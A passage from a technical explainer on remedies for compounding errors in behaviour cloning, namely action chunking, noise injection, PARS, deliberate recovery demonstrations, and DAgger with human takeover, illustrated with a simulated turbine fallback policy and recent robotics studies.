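The simulated turbine has only three actions, so the exponential result doesn't apply to it, but it could apply to a real turbine with a continuous fuel valve. Even then, the result describes a worst case, which may not occur in practice. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested has continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the length of the run.

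Rescues are often short, which limits quadratic error growth more than exponential growth. Over seven steps with ε = 0.001, T²ε is only 0.049, but an error that doubles at each step still grows by a factor of 128.

### Committing to several actions at once

One remedy for growing errors, which leaves the recording unchanged, is for the clone to predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out the whole sequence before it observes the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the machine is stable without feedback. The clone's faulty corrections then have less opportunity to destabilise the machine, and the machine's own stability damps the errors within each chunk. The required chunks are usually short,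 but predicting several actions and using only the first doesn't help.

Robot arms often meet this condition because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy requests, but the condition may hold less often than the theory suggests. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to actions in twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether their effects grew or shrank. The effects clearly shrank in few states. Among states with a clear result, they commonly grew, and letting the policy replan seldom reversed the growth.

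Chunking is therefore a poor remedy for a fallback policy on an unstable machine. On the small machine, any error at the start of a chunk would grow by 20 per cent per step until the chunk ended.

### No examples of recovery

A good teacher avoids dangerous situations, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover from them. Dean Pomerleau met this problem around 1990 with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. He trained it on camera images and a human driver's steering. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the images never showed the view from a van drifting off it. Pomerleau shifted and rotated the recorded images to imitate that view, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back. He could do this because he knew the geometry of the camera and how the van turned.

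Engineers can also push the machine off course while the teacher is in control, and record how he brings it back. *DART* (2017) does this with random noise on the teacher's actions, shaped to resemble the clone's likely errors. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simpler version with noise of a fixed size:

1. Record some of the runs normally.
2. In the other runs, add noise to each action before the machine carries it out.
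3. In those runs, store the action that the teacher intended, without the noise.
4. Train one clone on all the runs together.

If engineers stored the noisy actions, the clone would have to fit the noise as well. They need the normal runs because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear machine, and a clone trained only on noisy runs would learn the shifted path.

Zhang and colleagues show that this noise prevents a clone's errors from growing exponentially even on unstable machines, provided that the teacher keeps the machine stable and that both respond smoothly. The noise moves the machine furthest in the directions in which it is most sensitive, which are also those in which the clone's errors would grow. The method requires no further queries to the teacher afterwards. In their test on a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as methods that query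 the teacher repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse than plain noise.

Noise would also let the engineers identify the small machine's two coefficients. They couldn't do this from the recording in the discussion of coverage, because the teacher always applied −0.7x. At x = 0.5 he intends −0.35, which takes the machine to 0.25. If noise changes the action to −0.25, the machine goes to 0.35 instead. Changing the action by 0.1 changes the next state by 0.1, so the coefficient of u is 1, and that of x must be 1.2. The engineers only have to log the executed action alongside the intended one.

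Noise has two drawbacks for a fallback. Weak noise keeps the machine close to the teacher's path. If the noise never exceeds 0.1, the small machine stays within 0.2 of rest once it has settled, so the recording contains no rescue from 0.8. Strong noise is dangerous where the data would be most useful. When the turbine is at fuel 0.80 with humming of 1.95, only reducing the fuel avoids damage, so noise that replaced that action even once would damage the turbine. Engineers can use noise with a single trajectory only if they plan it before recording, because they can't add its effect on the machine's behaviour afterwards.

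### Recovery examples without the machine

*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) introduces PARS, a method that creates recovery examples from existing recordings alone. It applies to policies that plan 20 actions at a time. During training, PARS slightly alters the recorded position of the robot arm and has the policy make a new plan. Only the last ten actions of that plan must follow the demonstration, so the policy can use the first ten to choose its own route back.

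Older methods also alter the recorded position but require all 20 actions to follow the demonstration, so the policy learns to ignore the deviation instead of correcting it. Park and Lee compared the two approaches on 51 simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each and six kinds of policy. Their method, PARS, raised average success by 6.7 to 11.8 percentage points, while the older approach changed it by −3.1 to +3.2 points. For a transformer network, for example, success was 57.4 per cent with ordinary training, 59.3 per cent with the older approach and 67.7 per cent with PARS.

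These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Park and Lee report the best setting for each task, which favours lucky results. With 50 test runs per task, chance alone can move a result by several points. They also checked the mechanism by looking at what happened after the arm had gone off course. With PARS, four of the six kinds of policy moved back towards the demonstrated positions, and the other two drifted away less than before.

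Of the remedies so far, this one fits a finished recording best, although nobody has shown that it works with one demonstration instead of 100. It also assumes that the machine can rejoin the recorded path within ten steps. An arm in free space usually can, but the turbine sometimes can't. Suppose the recording contains the turbine's rescue from fuel 0.80 and humming 1.95, and the algorithm changes the humming to 2.05. No action can save the turbine from that state, but the algorithm would still train the policy to rejoin the successful rescue, because altering a recording doesn't reveal which states are beyond rescue.

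### Demonstrating recovery on purpose

The most direct remedy is to ask the teacher to demonstrate recoveries. *RaC* (2025) treats recovery as a separate skill, which people demonstrate alongside complete tasks and corrections. It changes the mix of recordings but keeps the training method the same.

A short recording can hold several rescues. Suppose the turbine's teacher starts at fuel 0.45 with normal humming, raises the fuel to 0.80, immediately lowers it to 0.40, and then alternates between 0.45 and 0.40 until the humming is normal again. This takes about 33 steps, so a recording of 324 steps has room for nine such rescues. The reward never falls below 0.5, far above the damage threshold of −1.

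These rescues are mild, because the humming is only 0.58 when the fuel reaches 0.80. To demonstrate a harder rescue, the teacher could wait at 0.80 before starting it. After two steps of waiting, the humming is 1.48 and he can still save the turbine. After a third, it is 2.36, which is above the limit of about 1.99, and damage is certain. The most useful demonstrations are thus those that leave the teacher the least room for a mistake. He should start with mild rescues and stop well before the limit, because he may know it only roughly.

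This remedy still uses a single recording, but for a different purpose. A plant's existing logs of normal operation won't contain such exercises, so someone has to run the plant specially to record them.

### False values for untried actions

A planner that learns from fixed data has to compare actions the teacher took with actions the teacher didn't take, for which it has no evidence. Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this problem worse. Suppose that ten untried actions would all lead to a worst reward of −2, below the threshold of −1. The planner's estimates are correct on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. There is then an 82 per cent chance that at least one of the ten looks safe.

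The worst-reward equation has no discount factor, so it passes such an error on without weakening it. If one doomed state looks safe, every state from which the machine can reach it may look safe too. The recorded rewards cap each score at the lowest reward on the way to the misjudged state, but this helps only slightly, because in a careful teacher's recording all of those rewards lie above the threshold.

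Hans and colleagues avoided this by giving untried actions a score of −∞, which made the learner overcautious. A natural compromise is to assume that similar actions have similar values, but this does no better in BurnSim. An engineer could set a limit L on how fast the worst reward changes with the fuel level, then give each untried action the value of the nearest recorded one minus L times the difference in fuel. This estimate is safe if L is large enough. At fuel 0.80 with humming of 1.95, holding the fuel leads to a worst reward of −3.97 and raising it by 0.05 leads to −13.46, so L must be at least 190. Every action one fuel step away from a recorded one then loses at least 9.5 points. No reward in BurnSim exceeds 3.61, so every untried action falls below the threshold, as it would with a score of −∞.

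The offline methods described earlier, such as FISOR, estimate values close to those of the safest recorded actions. This reduces the false values, but it can't determine the value of an action missing from the data. Recording rewards doesn't solve the problem of growing errors either, since Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential bounds also cover reinforcement learning from fixed data.

The learner's exploration eventually reveals the true values of untried actions. The fallback stayed fixed in the turbine study, but engineers could occasionally retrain it on the new transitions, which would gradually remove the excess caution. They would have to treat each new version as a new fallback, because the safety function's samples describe rescues by the old version and a retrained policy might be worse in some states even if it is better on average.

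### Letting the clone ask the teacher

A clone's mistakes lead to states that nobody could have predicted before training it. A finished recording can't show what the teacher would do there. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) for cases in which the teacher is still available:

1. Train a clone on the teacher's recordings.
2. Let the clone run the machine, and record the states that it reaches.
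3. Ask the teacher which action he would have taken in each of these states.
4. Add his answers to the data, train a new clone on everything and return to step 2.

During the early rounds, the teacher can take some of the steps himself, so that a poor clone doesn't waste time in states that a better one would never reach. At the end, the engineers keep the clone that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues prove that one of these clones has an extra cost of at most about uTε, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The bound requires roughly uT rounds, or 300 for runs of 100 steps with u = 3. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes unlimited data in every round.

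In practice, three or four rounds can make a large difference. *DreamVLA* (2026) compares DAgger with ordinary demonstrations on four tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. A trained expert policy acts as the teacher, and each figure is the success rate over 100 trials:

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary trajectories | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 ordinary trajectories | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
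| 800 trajectories, including three rounds of DAgger | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Training on four times as many ordinary demonstrations made practically no difference, but a policy trained on the same number of trajectories with DAgger succeeded in more than half the trials of a previously hopeless task. On tasks 2 and 3, DAgger's advantage is so small that it could be due to chance.

*I3L* (2026) reports a similar comparison on eight tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects, four of them long tasks on a real robot. The original clones succeeded in 25.6 per cent of trials on average. Adding a hundred demonstrations raised that by 32.7 percentage points, while adding a hundred corrections over four rounds raised it by 68.3. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), corrections also worked better than extra demonstrations on the four tasks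 in which a person could take over. Nobody could correct the robot in a fifth task, turning a marker within its hand, so the researchers had to use reinforcement learning.

These results seem to conflict with a proof by Foster and colleagues that, under certain conditions, no method of questioning the teacher can do better in general than cloning with the logarithmic loss. But real robots are unlikely to satisfy those conditions, because their actions are continuous, human teachers are inconsistent, and the network may be unable to reproduce the teacher exactly. Foster and colleagues warn that their result may not account for such practical matters.

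It is less clear whether the teacher has to stay available. The studies above compare corrections with ordinary demonstrations, but not with demonstrations with noise, which could be enough according to Zhang and colleagues. A direct comparison would be very useful to a plant that can record its teacher only once.

### Who keeps the machine safe while the clone learns

DAgger needs more than a single finished recording, because the teacher must label the states the clone visits. It also puts a faulty clone in control of the machine. This is harmless on a simulated humanoid, but on a turbine the clone could destroy the equipment before the teacher had labeled any states.

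The robot projects mostly use HG-DAgger, a version in which a person can take over. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), for example, an operator watches a robot fold clothes and intervenes when its state becomes unsafe, unstable or clearly poor, and these corrections are added to the training data. The operator intervenes less often as the clone improves, but still has to pay attention the whole time. Because the operator is the robot's fallback during training, the method can improve an existing fallback or replace a tired human one, but it can't be used where no fallback exists yet.

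Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, try to save the teacher's time. Their learner reports the reward it expects to earn, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if he can do better. The learner discovers the rest by exploring on its own, which again requires a fallback on a dangerous machine.

Most guarantees for such learners add up losses over time, so good steps can make up for a bad one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreparable mistakes. They score each step by the probability of avoiding a catastrophe and multiply these probabilities. This standard is much stricter, since a learner that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 steps.

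"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the helper's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn online, and the learner can apply an answer to similar situations, the paper's algorithm asks for help less and less often while its performance approaches the helper's. However, this guarantee only describes the long run, and it doesn't cover a learner that has one finished recording and no way to ask for help.

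The helper also has to answer in time. For the turbine at fuel 0.80 with humming of 1.95, an answer one step late would be useless.
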